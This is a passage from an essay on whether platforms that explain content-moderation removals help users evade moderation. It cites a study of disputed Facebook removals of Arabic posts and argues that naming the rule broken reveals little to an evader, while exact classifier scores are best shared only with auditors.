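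Researchers could test the objection that explanations teach evasion by sampling later posts, including ones that stayed up, from users who did and did not receive explanations. People who don't know which users received explanations would then label the posts. If the objection is right, users who received explanations should have more abusive posts among those that stayed up.

The usual reply is that secrecy gives little protection. Determined evaders can learn from the removals alone, by trying again until something gets through, while an honest author who made one mistake is left guessing. Unexplained removals can also give people a motive to evade. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) describes how, in 2021, some Arab users who believed that Facebook was censoring pro-Palestinian content wrote Arabic letters without their dots so that its systems could not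 read their posts.

Many people shared the users' doubts about the removals. Magdy and colleagues collected 448 deleted Arabic posts and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. About 60% of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% saw no need to moderate them. The users supplied the posts themselves, so the sample probably contains more disputed removals than usual. Still, a notice naming the rule and the offending passage would at least have shown these users what they disagreed with.

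The objection is more convincing for spam and organised abuse, where the same people post in large volumes and can exploit every detail. Article 17 already exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content. For a single author with one removed post, naming the rule and the passage seems to reveal little. Exact scores and word weights would be more useful to an evader and would add almost nothing to an appeal, so platforms can reasonably share those only with auditors.
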